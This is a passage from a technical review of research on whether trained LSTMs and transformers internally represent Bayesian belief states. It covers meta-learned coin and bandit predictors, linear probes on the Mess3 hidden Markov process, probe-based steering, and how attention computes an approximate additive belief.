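| Bandit, Normal(0, 1) | 0.415 → 0.010 | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |
| Bandit, Normal(0, 0.1) | 0.083 → 0.002 | 0.119 → 0.099 | 0.085 → 0.003 | 0.181 → 0.059 | 0.060 → 0.068 |

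For bandits, the behavior and output columns give differences in reward, apparently per step. For prediction, the output errors also seem to be averages per step, although the paper defines them as totals. An untrained network should forecast about equally badly from its own memory and from a mapped state, but on the coin, die and Gaussian tasks its behavior figure is about 20 or 21 times the figure in the last column. This would make sense if the behavior figure were a total over 20 steps and the last column an average. The difference affects how bad the reverse map looks. On the uniform coin, its error of 0.030, if it is per step, is about a hundred times the trained network's ordinary error of 0.0003 per step.

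Networks that started from different random weights behaved in nearly the same way by the end of training. Mikulik and colleagues measured the behavioral distance between every pair of networks at intervals during training and plotted the distances on a two-dimensional map. The ten runs differed early on, then followed similar paths toward the Bayesian solution. The networks learned different parts of the 20-step episodes at different times.

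The networks also predicted well on episodes longer than the 20 steps used in training. Mikulik and colleagues show results for 30 steps and report that the learned solutions generalized surprisingly well in further runs of up to 1,000 steps.

### Why the reverse map fails

Mapping the trained LSTM's states to Bayesian states gave small errors of both kinds in every task except one of the exponential ones. Mapping Bayesian states to LSTM states still gave large output errors after training. For the coin with a Beta(1, 5) prior and the second Gaussian task, these errors were more than half of what they had been before training. In the bandits, training reduced them in only one task, by 0.008. In the Beta(1, 1) bandit, a trained network acting from mapped Bayesian states earned 0.104 less per step than the exact solution, about the same shortfall as an untrained network acting on its own.

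Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' statistics are sufficient but not minimal. After HTH and THH, the LSTM might be in different states that both produce the right forecast, and training does not require these states to merge. If they stay separate, a map fitted by squared error from the single Bayesian state the two sequences share will predict a point between them.

This is plausible, but it should first appear as an error in the states, and the reverse state errors are small on the prediction tasks. If whitening gives each component a variance of one, as it normally does, an error of 0.015 for the uniform coin means that the counts explain about 98.5 percent of the variation in the two leading components. Those two components hold 94 percent of all the variation in the memory. The counts therefore explain at least nine-tenths of the total variation, which leaves at most a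 tenth for the order of the tosses.

The large errors are in the outputs, and the method may have caused some of them. Placing a Bayesian state in the LSTM means setting 62 of 64 components to their averages for the coin, and 508 of 512 for the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. The network may need those components to compute its output, even if it has exactly one memory state for each pair of counts, because those states could lie on a curved surface instead of a flat plane. The errors therefore show that the leading components are not enough to run the network, but not that the missing information is the order of the tosses. Comparing the full memory vectors after HTH and THH would test that more directly, but Mikulik and colleagues mention these two sequences only as an example of what might happen.

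### Could a stored history produce the same results?

The mapping that worked, from LSTM states to Bayesian states, would also work for a machine that only stored its past inputs, so its success doesn't by itself show that the network updates a compact belief. An anonymous reviewer raised a related objection in the public NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), saying they couldn't tell whether the structural findings were due to the LSTM or to the flexible network that mapped its states.

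Mikulik and colleagues reply that they reduce the memory to a few components before fitting the map, and that no map, however flexible, can give two outputs for one state. The second point answers the objection only for the reverse direction. The first is partly convincing. If the network gave every history an arbitrary code, a map fitted on 500 episodes would fail on the next 500. The map works on new episodes, so histories with similar counts have similar leading components. A network with this arrangement could still store the order of the tosses elsewhere in its memory.

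Untrained networks also have a low-dimensional memory, so training does not produce it. The leading components accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in untrained networks and 88 to 97 percent in trained ones.

Low state error in the bandits is almost no evidence of learned updating, because untrained networks had it too. Their state errors from LSTM to Bayes were between 0.028 and 0.119, and in the bandit with unequal priors the untrained network's error was lower than the trained one's. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send each input history along its own path through memory space, so it records the history without having learned anything. A fitted map can then extract the counts from that record.

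The output measure separates trained from untrained networks much better, falling from 0.162 before training to 0.0006 after on the uniform coin, but most of that fall reflects better forecasts. The measure compares the LSTM's own output with the Bayesian output for the mapped state, so an untrained network scores badly whatever its memory contains. A network that forecasts well would score well even if it stored every history.

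The coin tasks give better evidence from the network's internal states. State errors were large in the untrained network, and training reduced them by a factor of 11 to 19. Learning to forecast somehow organized the memory by counts. In the die tasks, the errors fell less, from between 0.05 and 0.09 to about 0.01.

The behavior is more convincing than the maps, though, as evidence against a table of histories. The coin test alone is weak evidence because the training data may have covered most of the possible sequences. The training plots run to ten million observations. If each toss counts as one, the networks saw 500,000 sequences, and about two-thirds of newly drawn 20-toss sequences would have occurred in training. The Gaussian sequences were new every time, but the networks still came within 0.014 or 0.030 of the ideal over 20 steps. This result, together with the runs of up to 1,000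 steps, is hard to explain without a rule that applies across histories.

Another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the failed reverse map could reflect spurious correlations, and that the agreement with the Bayesian solution might break down on tasks outside the training distribution. The longer runs address the second concern only for length. They don't include new priors or a comparison of internal states.

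Another reviewer asked whether it mattered that the trained network had generated the inputs for the bandit comparison. Letting the exact solution generate them changed the numbers only slightly. This offers limited reassurance, because the network and the exact solution both soon favor the better lever and so rarely produce histories with many pulls of both levers.

### Coins that change without warning

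The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) expressed doubt that results on tasks with exact solutions carry over to significant problems. Later work has mostly used such tasks, because checking a network requires a known answer, but has made the beliefs harder to track.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) used coins whose bias changes at unannounced points in a sequence of 256 tosses. Total counts of heads and tails are no longer sufficient, because tosses from before the last change give no information about the current bias. The predictor has to account for uncertainty about when the last change happened.

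One of their priors puts a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2. If there is a change, the same rule applies to each half, and so on. In a four-toss sequence that begins with two heads, the forecast for a third head is 5/6 under their prior over biases if the bias doesn't change at the midpoint, and 1/2 if it does. Two heads are slightly more likely without a midpoint change, because the first half then can't contain a change of its own, so the probability of no midpoint change rises from 1/2 to 6/11. The ideal forecast is the average of the two forecasts weighted by their probabilities, which is 15/22, or about 0.68.

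Genewein and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with a memory stack, and transformers. For every design, the best of ten runs came close to the exact Bayesian predictor, though the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error under the midpoint prior. Under another prior, which allows a change at any toss, every run of every design matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. There are about 10^77 sequences of 256 tosses, so almost no test sequence can have appeared in training, and the networks cannot have stored an answer for each history.

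Genewein and colleagues also tested networks on sequences of up to 4,096 tosses. Accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer, but not catastrophically, and the LSTMs with and without a stack did best. On sequences of 512 tosses, the networks gave too low a probability to a change at the midpoint, toss 256, where the training sequences had ended. In one example with no change, an LSTM did worst around toss 128, where a change was most likely in its training data, and around toss 384. So what the network had learned carried over to longer sequences, but so did expectations about position that no longer applied. The study compared only forecasts, so its results don't show how the networks stored their beliefs about past changes.

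### Adding prediction to training on reward

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applies the simulation method to networks that learn to choose actions. It compares two designs. In both, 256 recurrent units feed a narrow layer called the bottleneck, which has eight units in most of the bandit tasks. In the conventional design, every part learns from reward. In the other, the recurrent units and the bottleneck learn only by predicting the next observation and reward, and a separate part learns to choose actions based on the bottleneck's activity. A mild penalty also discourages unnecessary changes in the bottleneck at each step.

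On a two-armed bandit with 40 steps, both designs earned close to the best possible reward, but their internal states differed. Mapping Bayesian states to the bottleneck gave a state error of 0.008 with prediction and 0.054 without. In the recurrent layer, the error was 0.214 with prediction and 0.114 without. Prediction therefore produced a more compact belief in the bottleneck, while the recurrent layer still held much more than the counts. With prediction but no penalty, the bottleneck's error was 0.010, so prediction accounts for most of the improvement on this measure. However, squared error depends on the scale of the activations, and Kuo and colleagues don't mention rescaling the layers before comparing them.

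Kuo and colleagues' conventional networks also give cleaner evidence of non-minimal memory than the LSTMs did. In one task, each lever switches at random between two payout rates, and the belief consists of one probability per lever. Mapping the recurrent layer to the belief gave a state error of 0.0004, and mapping the belief to the recurrent layer gave 0.105. The output error was about 0.010 in both directions. The belief could therefore be mapped to a memory state that worked, but it did not determine the network's own state, as one would expect if the memory keeps extra details about the past. Mikulik and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on prediction tasks, with small state errors but large output errors when mapping from the belief to the network. The likely reason is that Kuo and colleagues map to the whole layer instead of a few components. They also saw the reservoir effect,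 with untrained recurrent layers that mapped well to Bayesian states.

The designs differed most in a task with 11 levers, where one of the first ten pays more than the rest. The eleventh pays little, but its payout identifies the best lever, so a payout of 0.3 means lever 3. Pulling it once should turn ten equal probabilities for the best lever into certainty. The state error from the Bayesian belief to the bottleneck was 0.023 with prediction and 0.513 without. The conventional networks learned to pull the eleventh lever but didn't consistently use what it revealed.

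Kuo and colleagues argue that better beliefs also generalize better. They trained both designs to locate a tiger that moves at random between two doors, using reports that were right 70 percent of the time, and tested them with reports that were right 80 percent of the time. The average return was −15.9 with prediction and −25.6 without. But the conventional networks had already fallen short of the best return at 70 percent, so the gap at 80 percent may carry over from training. A more reliable report should also move the belief further, so a network that kept using the 70 percent rule would update too little. The returns don't show whether either design did this.

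## Transformers trained on a three-state hidden Markov process

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the Mess3 process and found that a linear map from its activations reproduces the belief states in fine detail, even though nothing in a transformer's design forces it to represent a belief state at any one position. Later work on the same process, including an intervention on their original network, has made it less clear what that map picks up.

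### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues set α to 0.85 and x to 0.05, which makes the hidden states more stable and the symbols more informative than in the earlier worked example. Observing A first moves the belief to (0.850, 0.075, 0.075), and then observing B moves it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

Each symbol updates the current belief with its own function, which squeezes the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region near one corner. The beliefs that a Bayesian can reach therefore form a set made of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, so the plot is a fractal. *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* (2024) explains that this pattern will appear in any system from which one can read the three probabilities linearly. The fractal therefore adds no evidence beyond a close fit, although it makes a close fit easy to see.

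The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it read sequences of ten symbols. It was trained on a million batches of 64 newly generated sequences. Shai and colleagues then used ordinary least squares to fit a linear probe to the final residual stream, at every position of every possible sequence. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by at most 0.02. The error was 0.0003 when they used the activations after the final layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the 64 numbers and rescales them to a standard spread.

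Shai and colleagues also checked that the result was not an artifact. Probes fitted at several points during training showed the fractal emerging gradually, and the probe's error fell along with the network's prediction loss. Untrained recurrent networks can hold a readable record of their inputs, but this gradual emergence shows that the untrained architecture was not enough here. A probe fitted on 20 percent of the inputs did about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the sequences, the fitted map sent every activation to the center of the triangle.

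The shuffle result was almost inevitable, since a linear probe of this size can't memorize so many random beliefs. But it helps address one reader's suspicion that the fractal came from the way Shai and colleagues had plotted the data. The reader raised this objection when they first published the fractal result as a forum post in April 2024, and withdrew it after learning that they had applied only a linear map to the activations to produce the picture.

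A harder objection to answer is that a probe finding beliefs just before the output may have found only the forecasts, because beliefs and forecasts determine each other on Mess3.

### Beliefs that share a forecast

To separate the two, Shai and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on the random-random-XOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match). A predictor that starts with no information about its place in the cycle can reach 36 different beliefs over five hidden states, and many of these beliefs give the same next-symbol forecast.

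For example, the right forecast is even odds before any symbol, after a single 0, and after a single 1. If the next symbol is 0 in each case, the histories become 0, 00 and 10, and the right probabilities of another 0 are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. After 00, the predictor could be at any of three equally likely places in the cycle. In one, it has just seen the two random bits, so the next symbol must be 0. In the other two, the next symbol is random. The probability of a 0 is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. After 10, the exclusive-or of the two bits is 1 instead, so the probability of a 0 is 1/3. As on the 0-1-random process, merging beliefs that share a forecast would make later forecasts less accurate, unless the network used the earlier symbols again.

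For all 630 pairs of the 36 beliefs, Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the probe placed the two beliefs and compared this with the distance between the true beliefs and the distance between the true forecasts. Belief distances accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the probe's distances (R² = 0.95), and forecast distances for 31 percent. The network therefore kept information that was not needed for its next forecast. About 600 days after the forum post, Adam Shai wrote in a review of it that he regretted leaving this experiment out, and that colleagues were now testing the difference between next-symbol and far-future representations more precisely.

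No single layer of the network contained the belief geometry. The probe found it only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. They had expected the last layer to lose some of the geometry, because distinctions that do not affect the next forecast can disappear just before the output, but that doesn't explain why the earlier layers lack it too. *Constrained belief updates and geometric structures*, the write-up of a 2025 hackathon project, also recovered the geometry from combined layers, using a different transformer with four heads per layer and no layer normalization. Training of that transformer had stopped with a loss about 12 percent above the minimum. The hackathon team knows of no intuitive explanation for why the layers have to be combined.

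Each part of a transformer reads the residual stream only at its own layer. If a linear probe can find the belief only by combining several layers, then no part of the network has the whole belief available in linear form. The network could hold pieces of the belief without combining them, or it could hold the whole belief in a nonlinear form that the probe misses. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training happens to produce one.

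Joining the layers also makes the probe more flexible, and the process offers few sequences to test it on. Its rules allow only 436 different ten-symbol sequences, or 1,046 sequences including shorter ones. Four layers of 64 numbers give the probe 256 inputs, with which it could explain about a quarter of the variation in completely random beliefs for 1,046 sequences. Overfitting on that scale can't produce an R² of 0.95, and the error on this process also fell as the network's forecasts improved. But Shai and colleagues show held-out and shuffled controls only for Mess3, and these controls would have been more informative here. Their comparison also rules out only one alternative, a network that represents nothing but its next forecast. A network that kept the recent symbols themselves, spread over several layers, might also score well.

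### Training on every possible sequence

Shai and colleagues had not tested for Bayesian updating. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the network used the belief to make its predictions, Shai replied that they hadn't tried the experiment.

The training sequences are short, which makes this gap wider than it looks. With three symbols there are only 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of length ten, and training drew 64 million, so each came up more than a thousand times on average. Even ABCABCABCA, which switches state as often as possible and has a probability of about 7 in 100 million, should have come up about four times. The transformer had probably seen nearly every sequence that the experimenters later used to examine it, including those in the 80 percent of inputs held out from the probe in the control.

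The network was also large enough to store a table of beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, counts about 142,000 parameters in a transformer with the same dimensions, or about 4.5 million bits at 32 bits each. There are 29,524 histories of zero to nine symbols, and storing a belief for each as two eight-bit numbers would take less than half a million bits. This capacity doesn't make a table likely, since gradient descent may have trouble writing one into the weights.

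Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 such transformers from different starting weights, for ten million batches each, ten times as long as in the original experiment, and measured the probe's error throughout. The prediction loss in excess of the Bayesian minimum fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of training removed about the same fraction of it. After a short initial phase, the probe's error also fell roughly as a power law, and the fractal in plots of the recovered beliefs grew steadily sharper.

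One network then trained for 100 million batches. Its probe error stopped falling, rose again, and began to level off. If the activations had been approaching an exact encoding of the Bayesian beliefs, the error should have continued to fall. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that they were approaching something slightly different, perhaps because a transformer of finite size can't express the exact posterior. Write γ(n) for the relevant activations after n batches, α for the point they converge to, and β = α + δ for the exact encoding. If the squared distance to α shrinks as An^(−E), the squared distance to β is

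$$\|\beta-\gamma(n)\|^2 = An^{-E}-2(\gamma(n)-\alpha)\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2.$$

Early in training, the first term dominates and the error looks like a power law. At the end, only the last term remains, and the error plateaus. In between, the middle term can make the error dip below the plateau if the network passes close to β on its way to α. For example, suppose a network in one dimension moves from 1 toward 0 while the exact encoding sits at 0.1. Its squared error is 0.81 at the start, 0 as it passes 0.1, and 0.01 at the end.

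Farrugia-Roberts built this model after seeing the error turn upward, then used it to predict the plateau before it appeared. The model doesn't fit the measured curve quantitatively under the simplest assumption about the angle between the two vectors, and he presents it only as an illustration. The power laws are also rough, and he claims them for about the first 30 million batches.

He also sees the shared trend in loss and probe error as a hint against theories that treat networks as tables filling up with data. This evidence is weak. As he points out, it is only a correlation. His runs also covered the space of sequences even more thoroughly than the original. Each ten-million-batch run drew 640 million sequences, about 11,000 for every possible sequence, so the 1,024 sequences on which he measured the error had almost certainly all occurred in training. A network that stored a belief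 for each history, and refined its beliefs for rare histories later than those for common ones, might also improve smoothly.

### A probe that reads beliefs but can't change the forecast

Emneby and colleagues ran the experiment that the forum reader had asked about, on the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They recorded the activations at the final layer normalization for all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, then fitted probes with each sequence weighted by its probability. To steer the represented belief by a chosen amount, they made the smallest change to the activations that would change the probes' output by that amount. They started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered toward 496 targets spread evenly over it. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the network's forecast after the edit and the correct forecast for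 the target belief, summed over the three symbols and averaged over all the edits.

They compared three ways of choosing directions in the activation space. The first two were ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the fitting error. The third was distributed alignment search, which adjusts its directions by gradient descent until copying the activation along them from one input to another changes the output as the theory predicts. This third method isn't trained to read beliefs from the activations.

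| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Intervention loss | Variance along the chosen directions | Angle to the alignment-search directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 9.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 3.99 × 10⁻³ | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Alignment search | 3.21 × 10⁻³ | 1.88 × 10⁻³ | 9.72 | 0° |

The least-squares probe read the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with it had almost no effect. For scale, if each starting belief gave one state a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1, a forecast that never changed would have a loss of about 0.22. The ridge probe's loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.025 in each forecast probability.

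The explanation starts from how least squares assigns weights. One can describe the activations by their principal components, directions along which they vary independently of one another in the sense that their coordinates are uncorrelated. The fitting problem then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If z is the activation's coordinate along a direction, f is the belief probability to be read, both measured from their means, and n is the number of inputs, the best weight is

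$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. The weight then depends on the covariance divided by the variance, so a tiny covariance can give a huge weight to a direction that barely varies.

In a made-up example, one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.6 with the belief, so its least-squares weight is 0.15. A second direction has a variance of 10⁻⁸ and a covariance of 10⁻⁷, so its weight is 10. Including a direction lowers the squared error by its squared covariance divided by its variance, which is 0.09 for the first direction and only 10⁻⁶ for the second. The second direction still gets the larger weight because least squares minimizes the error with no penalty for large weights.

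The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 0.5 is almost entirely along the quiet direction, where a given change affects the reading most. It is 0.05 along the quiet direction and 0.00075 along the loud one. If the network's output depends on the loud direction, the intended effect would require a change of about 3.3 there, more than 4,000 times as large. In that case, the edit raises the probe's reading but leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

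Ridge regression keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n. If λ/n is 0.001, the quiet direction's weight falls from 10 to 0.0001 while the loud direction's weight stays at 0.15, so steering now moves the loud direction by the required 3.3. Too large a penalty does harm, and reading accuracy can't be used to choose the right size, because on the data used for fitting it always gets worse as the penalty grows. Emneby and colleagues therefore picked the λ with the lowest intervention loss from about a dozen candidates. None of the probes was fitted to interventions, but the chosen one was still much closer to the alignment-search directions than the least-squares probe was.

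They found the same problem in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B when they tried to read and change the birth years of 8,000 people. Copying the least-squares direction from one person to another left the intervention loss at 13.7, the same as doing nothing. A ridge probe reduced it to 7.1 and alignment search to 6.4. Ridge regression had not simply picked whatever varied most, since its direction had a variance of 3.83 and the highest-variance component had 25,570. Testing on held-out people would have exposed the bad least-squares probe in Llama-2-7B, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same kind of test would have missed the problem on Mess3, where the least-squares probe had a lower error on held-out sequences than the ridge probe (4.3 × 10⁻⁴ against 4.9 × 10⁻³) but still couldn't be used to steer the model.

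### How much of this is normalization?

A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight on Mess3. Emneby and colleagues do not explain why this direction covaries with the belief. Sampling noise can't be the reason, because they used every sequence up to length eight.

The normalization step is a plausible cause. It subtracts the mean of the 64 numbers so that they sum to zero, which leaves only rounding error along the direction that adds the same amount to all 64. (If the network then rescales each number by a learned factor, the direction changes, but there is still one with almost no variation.) A variance of 10⁻¹⁸ is a standard deviation of about one billionth, which is below the precision of a 32-bit number near 1. Rounding errors differ between inputs in an arbitrary but repeatable way, so over a finite list of sequences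 they will correlate slightly with almost anything. Dividing that small covariance by 10⁻¹⁸ would produce an enormous weight, so most of the probe's weight may reflect rounding error rather than anything the network learned.

This can't be the full explanation, though. If one removes that direction and rescales what remains, the variance along the probe's directions is still only about 10⁻⁷, tens of millions of times less than for the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues also ran alignment search within the seven components that hold over 99.9 percent of the probe's squared weight, and found no combination that affected the output. On unseen sequences, where rounding noise wouldn't help, the least-squares probe was still more than ten times as accurate as the ridge probe. Some of the quiet directions therefore seem to carry real information about the belief, but the output doesn't use that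 information. Deleting the dead direction, refitting the least-squares probe and steering again would show how much each explanation contributes.

The last stage of the network may explain where such information comes from. After the final normalization, a linear map converts the 64 numbers into three scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, so the forecast depends on only two of the 64 dimensions. Those two carry the logarithms of the forecast probabilities, up to a shared constant, whereas the belief is a linear function of the probabilities themselves. A linear map from these two dimensions can therefore recover the belief only approximately, and a more exact linear map has to use other dimensions to correct for the curvature of the logarithm.

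That would explain why both methods that steer well give a visibly distorted triangle. The distortion is small in absolute terms. The ridge probe misses at most about 3 percent of the variation in the beliefs, since their variance after a single symbol is already about 0.13 per coordinate. But the fine detail of the fractal lies in that small remainder, and at this stage of the network much of that detail probably comes from directions with no influence on the forecast. The same caution applies to the long training runs. If Farrugia-Roberts used an unpenalized probe, the late rise in its error could reflect changes in directions that don't affect the output. His plot of that run doesn't show whether the forecasts also got worse.

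### What steering at the last step can test

The ridge probe's success shows that changing the represented belief changes the forecast by about the right amount. This finding is modest because, at this point in the network, only the output map uses the edited vector. Steering would work just as well on a transformer that had stored its forecasts in a table.

The edit also cannot affect any other position, because it is made at the final normalization, after the last attention layer. So the experiment could not have shown that the network computes each belief from the previous one, even if it does.

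To test updating, an experimenter would have to edit an earlier layer at an earlier position and measure the effect at later positions. Suppose the sequence is AC, and the experimenter changes the belief after the A from (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) to (0.075, 0.850, 0.075), as if the first symbol had been a B. If the network computes the second belief from the first, its forecast for A after the C should fall from 0.348 to 0.148, and its forecast for B should rise from 0.148 to 0.348. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets similar requirements for claims about a transformer's internal states. The proposed states must predict the transitions between them on held-out data, interventions on a state must have effects specific to that state, and the trained network must be compared with an untrained one.

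If the forecasts did not respond, the network could be using either a lookup table or a general rule that computes each belief directly from the symbols. One way to distinguish these is to test the network on sequences absent from training, but ten-symbol Mess3 sequences are hardly ever absent by chance. The other is to examine the computation itself, which Piotrowski and colleagues attempted by working out how attention builds the belief.

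## How attention computes an approximate belief

Exact belief updating is recursive, so the belief after ten symbols depends on the belief after nine. A one-layer transformer can't work in this order, because attention collects vectors from all earlier positions at once. Each vector depends only on one symbol and its position, since no earlier layer has combined any symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the form Bayesian updating takes under this restriction, then compared it with the weights and activations of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

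### A sum of independent corrections

In the Mess3 process with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, an observer who knows only one symbol of a sequence, an A, has the belief (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) right after that symbol. The A adds a correction of (+0.267, −0.133, −0.133) to the average belief of 1/3 for each state.

The correction shrinks with each step. If a state has probability p now, its probability one step later is 0.7p + 0.15(1 − p), which equals 1/3 + 0.55(p − 1/3), so each step multiplies the distance from 1/3 by 0.55. For any Mess3 process, this factor is ζ = 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the hidden-state transition matrix.

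The approximation treats every past symbol as if it were the only evidence, and adds up the faded corrections:

$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,(b_{z_s}-\pi).$$

Here π is the average belief, z_s is the symbol at position s, and b_z is the exact belief after seeing only the symbol z. After AA, the approximate belief in the first state is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747.

| Symbols so far | Additive belief | Exact belief |
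|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| AA | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
| AB | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 |
| BBBA | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 |
| a long run of As | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 |

The errors arise because the additive formula doesn't account for what the other symbols have already revealed. Just before the second symbol of AB, the exact belief has faded to (0.480, 0.260, 0.260). Under Bayes' rule, the B then lowers the first state's probability by 0.164 and the third's by 0.089, because the first state was more probable. The additive formula lowers each by 0.133. In a long run of As, each further A changes the exact belief less as it approaches its limit, while the sum keeps adding the full correction and overshoots.

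These numbers use the posterior form of the correction, which is the exact probability of each current state given one past symbol. Piotrowski and colleagues also write the correction using each symbol's transition matrix, with every row rescaled to sum to one. The two forms differ for Mess3, although Piotrowski and colleagues treat them as equal. Rescaling the rows ignores the evidence that an A gives about the state before it, and makes every correction 0.709 times as long as in the posterior form. The first state then gets a probability of 0.626 after AA, and the three states get (0.343, 0.470, 0.187) after AB. The pattern of points differs only in size, not shape, so both forms give the same comparison with a network's geometry.

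### What the trained networks do

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each pair of values of α and x, using about 15 million symbols for each. Every transformer had one layer, a residual stream of 64 numbers and one or two attention heads. The researchers then recorded each transformer's activations for every sequence of up to ten symbols.

An attention head adds to each position a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each position it reads. For the head to compute the additive belief, the value vectors should encode the corrections, and the weights should make them fade with distance. Both were true at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each symbol, pointing toward the corners of a triangle. The weights hardly depended on which symbols were in the sequence, and each extra step of distance multiplied them by about 0.55.

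The decay rate is the more informative of the two results, because nothing in the architecture favors 0.55 over some other rate. By contrast, almost any successful one-layer network would have three evenly spaced clusters, since its value vectors can depend only on symbol and position, and Mess3 treats its three symbols alike.

Attention weights must also add up to one, whereas 1 + 0.55 + 0.55² + … adds up to 2.22. A network can divide all the weights by 2.22 and make the value vectors 2.22 times as long to compensate. But at the first position, the only symbol available gets all the weight, so its contribution would be 2.22 times what it should be. The theory therefore allows the vector at the first position to be shorter, provided that the second position gives it proportionally more weight. The trained network both shortened the vector and increased the weight. The theory also predicts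 what the symbol embeddings, the vectors that enter the attention layer, should contribute to the belief. The predicted direction is right at every position, but the sign is wrong at the first two, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

Plotting the sum for all sequences gives a fractal that is visibly different from the fractal of exact beliefs. The activations after attention showed the first fractal, and the activations after the feedforward layer showed the second. Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the activations' principal components, with at most a small rotation to line them up with the theory. They didn't fit a probe to the beliefs, so the plots don't depend on the kind of low-variance directions that made the least-squares probe on Shai and colleagues' network useless for steering. However, they compared the predicted and observed fractals only by eye, without measuring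 the error.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on another process with three hidden states. Dai and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head, and found that attention concentrated on a few recent symbols, which a linear probe could recover from the vector after attention. The network's output map was nearly identical to the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Such a predictor gives each symbol a separate contribution, so the result fits the additive account. But Dai and colleagues add the contributions on the scale of log probabilities, before the softmax, whereas Piotrowski and colleagues add them to the probabilities themselves. The two methods are almost the same when each symbol is weak evidence. Dai and colleagues also scored these predictors by how often the likeliest symbol was correct,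 which is too coarse a measure to show what the feedforward layer contributes.

### Why some processes need a second head

When x is greater than 1/3, the process stays in its current state less often than it moves to either of the others, and ζ is negative. In the extreme case, x = 0.5, the process leaves its state at every step and ζ is −0.5. With α = 0.6, seeing an A raises the probability of the first state to 0.6. One step later that probability is 0.2, which is below the average, and a step after that it is 0.4, which is above it. An A is therefore evidence against the first state an odd number of steps later and for it an even number of steps later.

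A single head can't produce this alternation. Its attention weights can't be negative, and each position's value vector is the same for every later position that attends to it. So the head can't use the same position to push the belief away from a corner one step later and toward that corner two steps later. Two heads can produce the alternation if their value vectors point in opposite directions and each head attends mostly to the distances where its direction is correct.

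Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely in this range and made worse forecasts, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution. The better forecasts alone would be weak evidence for that solution, since a second head adds general capacity. More specific evidence comes from the directions of the value vectors, which placed each symbol at opposite poles of the triangle in the two heads. The heads' combined effect also alternated in sign with distance, as powers of a negative ζ do.

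### What the feedforward layer has to repair

The predicted fractal matches the activations after attention most closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gets gradually worse outside that range. Simplex (2025), the research organization that two of the paper's authors belong to, says in its *Progress Report* that the prediction fits well, "though not perfectly", and that it has leads on the deviations, but doesn't describe them.

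One possible reason is that the sum stops being a set of probabilities. For x up to 1/3, it stays inside the triangle for every sequence only if α lies between 1/3 − x and 1/3 + 2x. With x = 0.15, that range is 0.183 to 0.633, close to the range where the theory fits. The agreement could be a coincidence, because Piotrowski and colleagues don't tie their range to one value of x, and nothing prevents an activation from lying outside the triangle. Still, sums outside the triangle show how inaccurate the approximation can get. In the process Shai and colleagues used, with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the additive formula gives the first state a "probability" of 1.289 after AA, where the exact value is 0.975. Their network had four layers, so it could make corrections in several stages. In the published version of their paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with more than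 one layer and report that later layers refine the approximate beliefs.

In a one-layer network, the feedforward layer has to make the entire correction. It stretches some regions of the first fractal and compresses others until the pattern matches the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this as a smooth nonlinear warp but have no formula for it.

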